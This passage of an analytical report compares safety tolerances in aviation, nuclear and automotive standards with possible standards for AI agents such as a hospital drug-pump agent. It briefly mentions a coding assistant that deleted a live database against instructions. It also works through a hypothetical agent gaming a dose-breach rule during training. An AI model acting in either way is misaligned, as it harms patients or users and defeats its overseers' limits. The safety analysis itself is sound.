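| Hazardous | Kills or seriously injures a small number of people other than the flight crew, or leaves the crew unable to work reliably | About $10^{-7}$ |
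| Catastrophic | Kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

There is no limit on how often failures with no effect on safety can occur, such as a broken seat-back screen. This is in effect a relevant-error standard, since it limits only the failures that affect safety.

The figure of $10^{-9}$ came from a rough calculation, which the FAA recounts. When British authorities certified Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. That made $10^{-7}$ per hour the ceiling for all such hazards together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

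$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. One failure condition at the limit would cause 0.075 accidents on average, which fits the FAA's description of an event not expected to happen during the life of the type. A hundred conditions at the limit would cause 7.5 accidents. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for accident rates, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

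A calculated $10^{-9}$ isn't sufficient either, because no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. The manufacturer has to assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would rule them out, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for it. It also treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two flight computers with the same programming mistake would give little protection under this rule, even if their circuits never failed together.

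Failure rates describe mechanical wear better than programming mistakes. A pump wears out at some average rate, but a software mistake is present from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. Because nobody can exhaustively test a complex, highly integrated system, the FAA allows manufacturers to rely instead on "development assurance", which means carefully recorded requirements, reviews and checks that become more rigorous as the possible harm grows. Manufacturers therefore don't run software for billions of hours to establish that it meets the "one in a billion" figure, the best-known number in machine safety.

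### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the international standard IEC 61508 plays a similar role for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers identify each safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows, and decide how much it has to reduce the risk. They then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The standard has two separate scales:

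| Level | Function used rarely: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Function used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, so its reliability is measured by how often it fails when needed. This per-demand scale applies to functions that are needed no more than once a year. A function that runs all the time can cause harm at any moment, so its scale counts failures per hour. Figures in the two columns can't be compared directly. For example, a valve that fails once in 2,000 demands and a speed controller that fails once in 20 million hours both fall within SIL 3. The standard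 also has requirements for design and development, so meeting the failure rate alone isn't enough.

If the hospital borrowed this standard, the pump agent would be rated by failures per hour because it runs continuously. The hospital's illustrative tolerance of one breach in ten million hours is $10^{-7}$ per hour, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The reactor operator with the stuck valve would be rated by probability of failure per demand. If the operator were a piece of equipment, a probability of 0.042 would fall in SIL 1, the lowest band. Even SPAR-H's unadjusted figures, which add up to 0.011, would just miss SIL 2.

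### The 1% rule

Aviation medicine has a calculation that combines the unreliability of pilots with the $10^{-9}$ limit to which aircraft are built. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a crew of two if the predicted risk of medical incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. The rule grew out of a 1973 paper by the physician Ian Anderson and a proposal that Hugh Tunstall-Pedoe made at a British workshop on aviation cardiology in the 1980s. European authorities adopted it. Canada uses 2%, and the FAA has not adopted the rule.

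According to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), some countries aimed for at most one fatal accident from any cause in $10^7$ flying hours. They allotted a tenth of that to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to medical incapacitation, so the limit for medical incapacitation was one fatal accident in $10^9$ hours.

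The other half of the calculation starts with the pilot. A year has 8,760 hours, so a risk of 1% a year is about $10^{-6}$ per hour. The rule assumes that only 10% of a flight is critical, and that the second pilot fails to take over safely in 1 of every 100 incapacitations during that time:

$$\frac{0.01}{8{,}760} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The conversion to hours is arithmetically correct, but it spreads the risk evenly over the whole year, including time asleep. It also describes a pilot at the limit, and most pilots are well inside it. Evans and Radcliffe counted 36 incapacitations and four sudden deaths among UK professional pilots in 2004, on duty and off. They treat the resulting rate of 0.25% a year, or about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, as a minimum. They also cite a fairly similar rate for US airline pilots of 0.045 per 100,000 flying hours,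 or $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Age had a strong effect, with men in their sixties at five times the risk of men in their forties. The ICAO chapter notes that if both pilots in a crew are at the limit, the chance that one of them collapses is double that for a single pilot at the limit.

The 10% for critical time represents the first and last three minutes of a one-hour flight. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, rechecked the rule for the FAA. They used an average flight of two hours and put the critical share, the time below 1,500 feet, at 3%, so the old figure was cautious. But the rule also assumes that a pilot's collapse at cruising altitude never causes a fatal accident, although the other pilot then has to finish the flight alone. They list this among the rule's weakest assumptions. If one in a thousand collapses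 outside the critical period ended in a fatal accident, the total risk of a fatal accident from a pilot's collapse would roughly double.

The figure of 1 in 100 for the second pilot rests on even less evidence. In 1984, the medical director of a British airline reported on more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations during routine simulator checks. In about 800 of them, a pilot quietly stopped functioning at a critical moment, with no other major failure. One in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash, which implies about two crashes. With so few, the true rate in the simulator could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03% to 0.9%. The rule uses 1% because crews in a simulator may be expecting trouble. That allowance seems sensible, but it is a guess, and Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggest repeating the study.

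The limit depends heavily on that guess. With their updated figures, a pilot with a 1% annual risk of incapacitation adds about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ fatal accidents per hour, and a pilot with a 5% risk adds $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$, which exceeds the target. If the second pilot fails only 1 time in 400, as in the simulator, an incapacitation risk of up to 11.4% a year would meet the target.

Whatever the right value is, it depends on the crew and its training as much as on the individual. The ICAO chapter describes a "two communication" rule: pilots should suspect that a colleague is incapacitated if the colleague doesn't respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one message about a significant departure from the planned flight or standard procedure. Without such a rule, a pilot might wait too long to take the controls from a colleague who looks well.

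This calculation depends mainly on having a second pilot. For a pilot flying alone, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour would mean an incapacitation risk below 0.0009% a year. The average UK professional pilot's risk is nearly 300 times that, so ICAO says the rule cannot apply to solo pilots in public transport. Accident records are consistent with this. *Pilot Incapacitation* (Newman, 2007) reports 98 cases of incapacitation and ten fatal accidents in Australian data from 1975 to 2006, and all ten accidents were in single-pilot aircraft. Five pilots on US scheduled airlines died in the cockpit between 1993 and 1998, and none of those flights resulted in aircraft damage.

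The 1% rule covers only illness. The ICAO chapter allots a tenth of all fatal accidents to human failure, but it also says that human failure of some sort causes most accidents, so the tenth is a target, not the actual share. The calculation leaves out healthy pilots who make bad decisions, and it may be harder to take over from them. ICAO notes that training in handing over control has worked very well for physical incapacitation but seems less effective when a pilot is mentally impaired while still able to talk and fly.

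### Are human drivers right 9,999,999,999 times in 10 billion?

Some estimates of human reliability are much higher than the nuclear figures. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from about one US traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, this rate equals one fatal failure in $10^{10}$ decisions. (The post gives the success rate as 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many.) The post concludes that drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model of the time.

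The death rate is reliable enough, but the 100 decisions per mile are a guess, and the failure rate per decision depends directly on it. With ten decisions per mile, the driver fails once in $10^9$ decisions, and with a thousand, once in $10^{11}$. Measuring by the hour avoids the guess. At an average of 30 mph, 100 million miles take 3.3 million hours, so the same drivers are involved in about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. That is 300 times the FAA's limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for a single catastrophic failure condition, even though the guess of 100 decisions per mile puts the drivers' failure rate per decision at a tenth of $10^{-9}$.

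Commenters on the post raised a better objection, which is that most driving decisions aren't life-or-death, because another decision can correct them. A driver who drifts out of the lane steers back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver makes a mistake in one decision in a thousand, which is one every ten miles. If the driver or someone else corrects 99.9% of those mistakes, and one in ten thousand of the rest kills someone, the result is again one death in $10^{10}$ decisions:

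$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-10}$$

So the estimate is compatible with a driver who makes mistakes all the time. Comparing it with an image classifier's error rate is also misleading, as one reply pointed out, because a wrong label is a single error, while a death happens only after every chance of recovery has failed. Other replies gave some of the credit to road and vehicle engineers, who have spent a century making driving mistakes easier to avoid and less deadly. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is one reason British law on automated vehicles refers to a "careful and competent" driver instead.

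### How often pilots save the aircraft

People also correct the machine's failures, but accident statistics tend to leave this out because a flight that a pilot saves usually doesn't count as an accident. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers and airlines, drew on reports from cockpit observers on ordinary flights. Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Most of these malfunctions are minor, and nobody knows how many would have ended in an accident without the pilots. One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often pilots rescue a malfunctioning aircraft, and the real figure is probably far lower.

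In 2008, one of three units that supply flight data on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false readings, and the flight-control computers twice pitched the aircraft's nose down at cruising altitude. More than a hundred people were injured, some seriously, but the crew regained control and landed. Pilots more often have to take over from an incapacitated colleague. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) describes a survey in which almost a third of the pilots who responded had been incapacitated at some time and needed a colleague to take over their duties. Flight safety was significantly threatened in 3% of cases. Stomach upsets are the most common cause, and they usually leave time for an orderly handover.

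The FAA's guidance gives manufacturers credit for such rescues without assigning a probability of crew error, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify. If specialists agree that the crew will recognise the warning and that the response won't overload them, the manufacturer may treat the response as successfully carried out. Nuclear analysts would include a probability of error. Suppose a failure happens once in a million hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilots diagnose it and act. With SPAR-H's unadjusted error probability of 0.011, the rate of loss is $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, eleven times the limit. SPAR-H's values come from control rooms and may not suit cockpits, but the comparison shows how much assuming a successful response can lower the calculated risk.

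Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on readings from one sensor. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would promptly recognise a malfunction and counter it with a procedure they already knew. That assumption proved wrong in 2018 and 2019, when false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. The crews faced several alerts at once and lost control, and 346 people died. The FAA issued guidance in 2024 in response to a law that Congress passed after the crashes. It puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

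### Where the two regimes meet

Both regimes tolerate some failures, and accept more frequent ones where the harm is smaller. Both also limit approval to particular conditions. The reactor operator's licence is for a named plant, and the manufacturer's analysis covers the aircraft's approved operating envelope. Finally, both avoid depending on a single fallible part, whether that is a piece of equipment (the single-failure rule) or a person (the second pilot).

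The standards for human operators and automated systems differ most in what counts as evidence. An examiner watches a person perform a small sample of the job, assumes they can do the rest, and checks again a few months or years later. For a machine, the manufacturer starts from the harm and works backwards through every failure that could cause it, and approval of the design covers every copy. A dangerous fault in the design is also present in every copy, whereas an airline can retrain a pilot who fails a check while the others keep flying.

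Responses to mistakes have traditionally differed too. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "person approach", which blames individuals and trains or disciplines them, from a "system approach", which treats human error as unavoidable and redesigns the system around the person. They argue that developers of AI agents have mostly followed the person approach, since they usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends looking at the entire system around an AI before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

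An AI agent does an operator's work but is presented to regulators as equipment, so it isn't obvious whether it should meet the standards for operators or those for equipment. The 1% rule suggests that the answer depends on the agent's role. Suppose an agent replaces the second pilot and takes over only when the human collapses. To leave the rule's calculation unchanged, it needs to succeed in 99 of 100 emergencies. But the agent is switched on for the whole flight. If it could wrongly take control and crash the aircraft, that would be a catastrophic failure condition, which must be limited to $10^{-9}$ per hour and must not be possible through any single failure. The same agent would then have to meet a lenient standard per emergency and an extremely strict one per hour. If it replaced both pilots, the factor of 0.01 would no longer apply, because there would be no second pilot to take over.

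A nurse on the unit can catch some of the pump agent's mistakes, and how many depends mainly on how much time the nurse has. If THERP's control-room figures carried over to a ward, staff would miss about one in a thousand wrong rates when they had half an hour to notice, and one in ten when they had ten minutes. If a drug can injure the heart within a minute, staff have almost no time to intervene, so the agent and the equipment around it would have to provide nearly all of the safety.

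## Which errors are the relevant ones?

To decide which of the pump agent's possible errors to tackle first, a hospital can estimate the expected harm from each. Expected harm combines how often a situation comes up, how likely the agent is to fail in it, and how much damage the failure does:

$$H = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,h(s)$$

As in the example of the car in the rain, $w(s)$ is the share of tasks that occur in situation $s$, and $p(s)$ is the chance of failure there. The new term, $h(s)$, is the average harm from such a failure, in whatever unit the hospital chooses, such as extra days in intensive care.

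### Rare failures can do most of the harm

Suppose agent A fails once in 100 tasks, and each failure costs 1 unit of harm. Agent B fails only once in 1,000 tasks, but a tenth of its failures cost 1,000 units and the rest cost 1. Their expected harm per task is:

$$H_A = 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

$$H_B = 0.001 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.1009$$

B fails a tenth as often as A but causes ten times the expected harm. Nearly all of that harm comes from serious failures that happen once in 10,000 tasks. Removing every minor failure would lower B's expected harm only from 0.1009 to 0.1, while removing one in ten of the serious failures would lower it by about eleven times as much.

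An ordinary trial would probably miss B's serious failures. In 1,000 tasks, A would fail about ten times and B about once, with a 90% chance that B would have no serious failure. A buyer who compared failure counts would choose B. The comparison also depends on someone's estimate of the harm. If each of B's serious failures caused less than 91 units of harm, B would be the safer choice.

A coarse severity scale can hide the difference too. Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of the breach, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Suppose every failure of A and B breaks a constraint, and a judge rates the 1,000-unit failures high and all the others low. A's risk is then 0.0025 and B's about 0.0003, so B looks nearly eight times safer. The scale gives the worst breach only four times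 the weight of the mildest, which may be adequate for an agent that does office work but not for one that can kill a patient.

The same formula can rank the errors of a single agent. Here it is for three situations the pump agent might face, with invented figures:

| Situation | Share of infusion hours | Chance of failure in an hour | Harm per failure | Expected harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
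| Spelling mistakes in the patient's notes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| A late reading from the monitor | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Weight entered in pounds | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |

Spelling mistakes cause almost 99% of the failures, while the weight mix-up causes more than 99% of the harm.

### When an attacker chooses the situation

The formula treats $w(s)$ as a fact about the world, like the share of days with rain. An attacker can change it. B's serious failures are rare only because the situations that trigger them are rare. Suppose an attacker learns to create one of those situations, and B fails in it every time. Each attacked task then costs 1,000 units, so an attacker who reaches one task in 10,000 doubles B's expected harm. If attackers reach a share $q$ of all tasks, the expected harm becomes

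$$(1-q)\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,h(s) \;+\; q\,\max_{s\in R}\, p(s)\,h(s)$$

where $R$ is the set of situations that the attacker can bring about.

Past records are little help in estimating $q$, which may stay at zero for years and then jump when someone publishes an attack method. The hospital therefore has to consider the worst reachable case separately, without discounting it for rarity. In that case, the loss per task is at most 1 unit for A and 1,000 for B.

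Which situations are reachable depends on what a person can access. A visitor who can type into a bedside tablet can create different situations from someone who controls the monitor's readings, and no agent could protect a patient from someone who swaps the drug in the bag. The hospital can shrink $R$ by restricting access, or reduce the harm with a hard cap on the dose.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), also called ISO 34502, gives the example of an attack that uses stickers on traffic signs to fool a car's sensors. Under the standard, security engineers identify the relevant attacks, and safety engineers then evaluate whether the car is robust enough against them. This split makes sense, but if the security team dismisses an attack as too unlikely, the safety team may never test the car against it.

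A hospital could treat an error as relevant if its expected harm would be a noticeable share of the total harm the hospital is willing to tolerate, or if someone could cause the error on purpose and the result would be unacceptable.

### Criteria in use

Engineers rarely know all the numbers in the formula, so they also rely on rougher criteria: severity, exposure, reversibility, foreseeability and preventability. Severity corresponds to $h(s)$ and exposure to $w(s)$, but the other three match the formula less closely.

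ISO 34502, which covers automated driving on motorways, shows how engineers can account for exposure. They describe the scenarios a vehicle can encounter within its operating domain, then look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor is "critical", and engineers choose a representative set of critical scenarios for testing. They can use traffic monitoring, accident records and insurance data to decide, for example, how abruptly other cars should cut in during these tests.

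The standard also singles out combinations of mild risk factors, such as snow, poor light and another driver cutting in aggressively. Multiplying the factors' separate frequencies can understate how often such combinations occur. If it snows in 2% of driving hours and the light is poor in 20%, multiplying gives 0.4% of hours with both. But if the light is poor in half of all snowy hours, both actually occur in 1% of hours.

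This scenario analysis deliberately ignores the weaknesses of particular systems, such as the objects that one car's image classifier tends to mislabel, so a regulator can reuse the same scenarios for different vehicles. Engineers look for system-specific weaknesses in a separate analysis. An AI agent needs both, because someone who studied only how people play Go would not recognize KataGo's ring positions as a risk factor.

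Reversibility affects how much harm an error does. If the pump agent sets the rate slightly too low, it can raise the rate a minute later, but if it sets the rate too high, nobody can remove the drug already infused. Rabanser and colleagues list irreversible side effects among the ways that agents cause harm, and mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. A recent backup would limit the damage to a brief disruption, but without one the loss could end the business. A severity rating should therefore account for whether anyone can undo the damage, and how quickly.

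An error should still count when someone else prevents the harm. ISO 34502 defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it. If an automated car cuts in too closely and the driver behind brakes in time, the scenario is still hazardous. The same rule makes sense for the pump agent. An alert nurse lowers the expected harm of a wrong rate, but the error should stay on the list because the nurse may be busy next time.

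Foreseeability is central to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). The standard deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a car misreading its surroundings because its designers didn't allow for certain conditions. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers, or who thinks the automation is on when it is off. Its scope excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, as well as cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard. In a hospital, a nurse silencing a pump's alarm on a hectic shift would count as foreseeable misuse, but a nurse rewiring the pump would not.

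Preventability limits the list to accidents that someone could have avoided. One sample objective in ISO 34502 is that the automated system can prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could. If a lorry sheds its load too close ahead of a car for any driver to stop, hitting the load is not a failure under this objective. That seems a fair way to assign blame but a weaker guide to robustness, because an automated car might have reacted faster or kept a longer gap. Even if neither would have helped, the people in the car are still hurt, and the operator may have to lower the speed or avoid the road.

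### Hazards that nobody has found yet

All these criteria apply to errors that someone has thought of. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to deal with those that nobody has. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of simulation software, explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car handles motorway traffic in light rain, and engineers have tested it | The car would cope with a parade of horses, but nobody has checked |
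| Unsafe | Low sun blinds the camera, and engineers know it | A reflective lorry looks like open sky to the camera, and nobody has noticed |

The priority is to discover unknown hazards so that engineers can improve the sensor, restrict when the system may operate, or have it hand control back to the driver.

Engineers can search for hazards they don't yet know about. ISO 34502 suggests testing randomly chosen scenarios and varying the details of known hazardous ones. If a car has trouble with a braking lorry in heavy rain, for instance, engineers can change the distance, speed and rain thousands of times in a simulator to see what else goes wrong. After release, the manufacturer continues the search by monitoring incidents on the road.

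The manufacturer must ultimately show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further, unknown hazards is "sufficiently low", according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* from ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle testing. An every-error standard would require that no unknown hazards remain, whereas ISO 21448 allows some if the manufacturer can argue that drivers will rarely meet them.

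### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which would probably include the pump agent because it would be part of a medical device. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its operating environment (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their vulnerabilities, including with adversarial inputs.

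The article that includes the phrase "as resilient as possible" seems, as a whole, closer to the relevant-error standard. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and protection against attacks that suits the circumstances and the risks. The phrase alone sounds close to the every-error standard, since it makes no exception for trivial errors. It is also hard to know when a product is as resilient as possible, because a pump maker could always run another month of tests. The article doesn't set a tolerance. The Commission's task is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which leaves the numbers to technical standards and manufacturers.

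These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, kept their wording but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model already on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

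Under the amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to an agent that runs industrial machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, also by 2 August 2028. Cars already had their own approval rules, which are due to gain similar requirements later. For medical devices, the Commission can limit parts of Article 15 where existing product law protects people at least as well. The pump, the factory robot and the car may therefore have different robustness rules, all based on Article 15.

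### Specifying what must not happen

So far, the method assumes that people can recognise failures. Byrnes doubts whether people can specify what an AI running a company should do, which challenges that assumption. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* was partly a response to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for AI systems in various applications.

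Byrnes points out that nobody could have written such a document for Amazon's cloud-computing business in 1994, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. An AI that could found and run a company would be valuable because it could work out things its owners hadn't thought of. One commenter on the post adds that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, which get longer as the models improve. That shows the approach can work for today's chatbots, but not that it would cover an agent that invents new kinds of work.

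Another commenter suggests specifying the unwanted outcomes instead, and points to the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, its designers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state the system must prevent, without specifying everything else the device should do.

Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, argues that engineers should shift their focus from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, because a system can be unsafe even when every part works. A presentation hosted by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, mentions a spacecraft whose software incorrectly registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, which more reliable engines would not have prevented.

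Leveson's method is called STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what. They then work out which commands could be unsafe, and finally look for scenarios that could cause those commands. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the pump agent, they might look like this:

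| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Blood pressure falls, and the agent does nothing | Raise the rate or call a nurse within two minutes of a dangerous fall |
| Given when it does harm | The agent raises the rate while the pressure is already too high | Never raise the rate when the pressure is above the upper limit |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent sets the rate for a new drug before the nurse has changed the bag | Never use a new drug's settings until the nurse confirms the change |
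| Stops too soon or lasts too long | A temporary high rate continues after the pressure recovers | End a temporary increase within a minute of recovery |

The hospital can write these constraints without specifying the right rate for every patient at every moment. This makes the list of relevant errors much shorter than a list of every possible mistake, and each entry is clearly linked to a loss.

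But analysts using this method still have to specify some of what the agent should do. They can't tell that a command is missing unless they know when the patient needed it. Doctors can determine that for a falling blood pressure, but for an AI that runs a company, it may be as hard as writing the original specification. Hazard analysis is therefore a better answer to Byrnes's objection for prohibitions than for duties.

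Byrnes's warning about loopholes applies even to prohibitions, although it was a reply to a general proposal to list what an AI must not do, not to Leveson's method. Byrnes adds that if the AI obeyed the spirit of the list rather than the letter, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a long list. Byrnes also argues that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either the letter or the spirit.

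The pump agent's illustrative tolerance contains a loophole. Exceeding the maximum dose doesn't count as a breach if the excess is under 10% and lasts less than a minute. If developers trained the agent to keep blood pressure on target and penalised it only for breaches, it could run at 9% above the maximum for 59 seconds, drop to the maximum for one second, and repeat. Over an hour, the patient would get almost 9% more than the maximum dose with no recorded breach. The agent wouldn't need to be especially clever or want to deceive anyone, because trial and error during training could lead it to this pattern. A limit on the total dose per hour would close the loophole, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

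Once someone notices that the hourly total also needs a limit, a limiter outside the agent can enforce it, just as it caps the rate. "Don't break the law" has no such limiter, because applying that rule takes judgement about what people did and meant. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong against relying on a list of prohibitions for an AI that runs a company, but much weaker against a cap on a drug pump.

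### Relevance in hindsight

A hazard analysis still depends on what the analysts know. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe mobile robots that have to avoid people and vehicles in open work yards. If the safety engineers don't know about some kind of moving object in the yard, the robot's evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for it, and the robot would then cause an accident while doing what its designers specified. Adler and Klaes argue that engineers can hardly foresee every relevant scenario in places like this.

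The relevant-error standard has a serious problem if people can tell which errors are relevant only after an accident, because it then gives them nothing to test beforehand. Manufacturers can also defend a bad design too easily, since they can always say that the fatal error wasn't on anyone's list. Hindsight can also lead people to judge designers too harshly. Key bounce seems an obvious danger once someone has described it, and an investigator who knows how a patient died may think that any competent designer would have foreseen it.

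Starting from the losses to be prevented solves part of the problem, because dangerous outcomes are usually far fewer than their possible causes and people are more likely to know them in advance. Hospitals knew that an overdose could kill long before anyone had heard of key bounce. A designer who lists possible faults may miss key bounce, but will still want a dose limit after asking what must never reach the patient.

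Analysts can also list the assumptions behind a safety measure and ask what would make each one false. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The camera must be able to sense that heat through whatever a worker is wearing. Writing this assumption down makes thick winter clothing an obvious thing to test before anyone gets hurt. For the pump agent, analysts might start with the assumption that the blood pressure reading comes from the right patient, then run a test in which someone connects the wrong monitor.

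A hospital could reserve part of its tolerance for causes nobody has identified. Suppose it accepts one breach in ten million hours and reserves half of that. A thousand pumps running all year would have about 0.4 breaches from unidentified causes. If the true rate of these breaches were one in a million hours, the hospital would see about nine in the first year and know that its list of causes was badly incomplete. By then, about nine patients would have had an overdose or an infusion that stopped unnoticed.

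Near misses can give an earlier warning. If the dose limiter blocks 99 of every 100 excessive commands, a hospital will have about 99 near misses to investigate for each command that gets through, and it may find the cause before anyone is injured. But this works only for harms that someone has thought to measure. It also requires the first real accident to be one that people can recover from, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI systems that would allow no second try.

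## Is it enough to match a human operator?

A hospital could avoid arguing for a tolerance from scratch by asking only that the pump agent be at least as safe as the nurse who would otherwise set the rate. This is the human-equivalence standard. It is appealing because people already accept the risks of human operators, and a machine that matches them adds no risk overall. Regulators of automated cars have done the most to write the standard down, and automated cars have produced the most data on whether a machine meets it.

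Matching a human operator means little as a standard unless it specifies which human. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers account for 10% of all miles and half of all crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, times the average rate per mile. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver crashes at 0.9 times the average rate, which is about 62% more often than sober, rested, attentive drivers.

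### Three human drivers

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, considered three standards for automated vehicles, according to the UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026):

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

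All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions therefore recommended in 2022 that ministers set the standard.

The average driver is the easiest of these to measure, because police record the crashes of good and bad drivers together. *Automated vehicles* (2025), by the British safety charity RoSPA (the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents), notes that British courts already use the competent and careful driver as a benchmark in cases of careless or dangerous driving. But nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no known crash rate for a machine to match.

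Most human drivers never cause a serious accident. RoSPA cites estimates that a typical UK driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, and that a serious or fatal collision happens once every one to two million miles. At those rates, between 75% and 87% of drivers never have one. A fleet that drives 100 million miles covers about 350 driving lifetimes, and at the same rates it would have 50 to 100 serious collisions. It could keep a clean record only by being far safer than human drivers. A regulator who required a clean record from a fleet would come close to applying the every-error standard to any mistake that could put the car at fault.

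### What Britain has proposed

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for authorising self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads than Britain would otherwise have. The draft principles that the Department for Transport published on 17 June 2026 set "equal to" as the minimum.

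The department argues that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average, so cars that match them should reduce casualties. It also found no agreed definition of a higher standard. Many of the behaviours people listed as better than careful and competent also appeared in descriptions of careful and competent driving. A stricter British rule would go beyond the international one, and the department expects it to delay the cars and their benefits.

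Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour. For example, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and operate only within the limits of its design. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because British deployments are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, some local collision records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

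Behaviour is easier to examine before release. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one who would qualify for the training programme for driving examiners. But this approach infers safety from behaviour. The department considers that vehicles that demonstrate careful and competent behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Examiners make the same inference about reactor operators, but it is weaker for a machine. KataGo, for example, would have passed any ordinary examination in Go despite its vulnerability to ring attacks.

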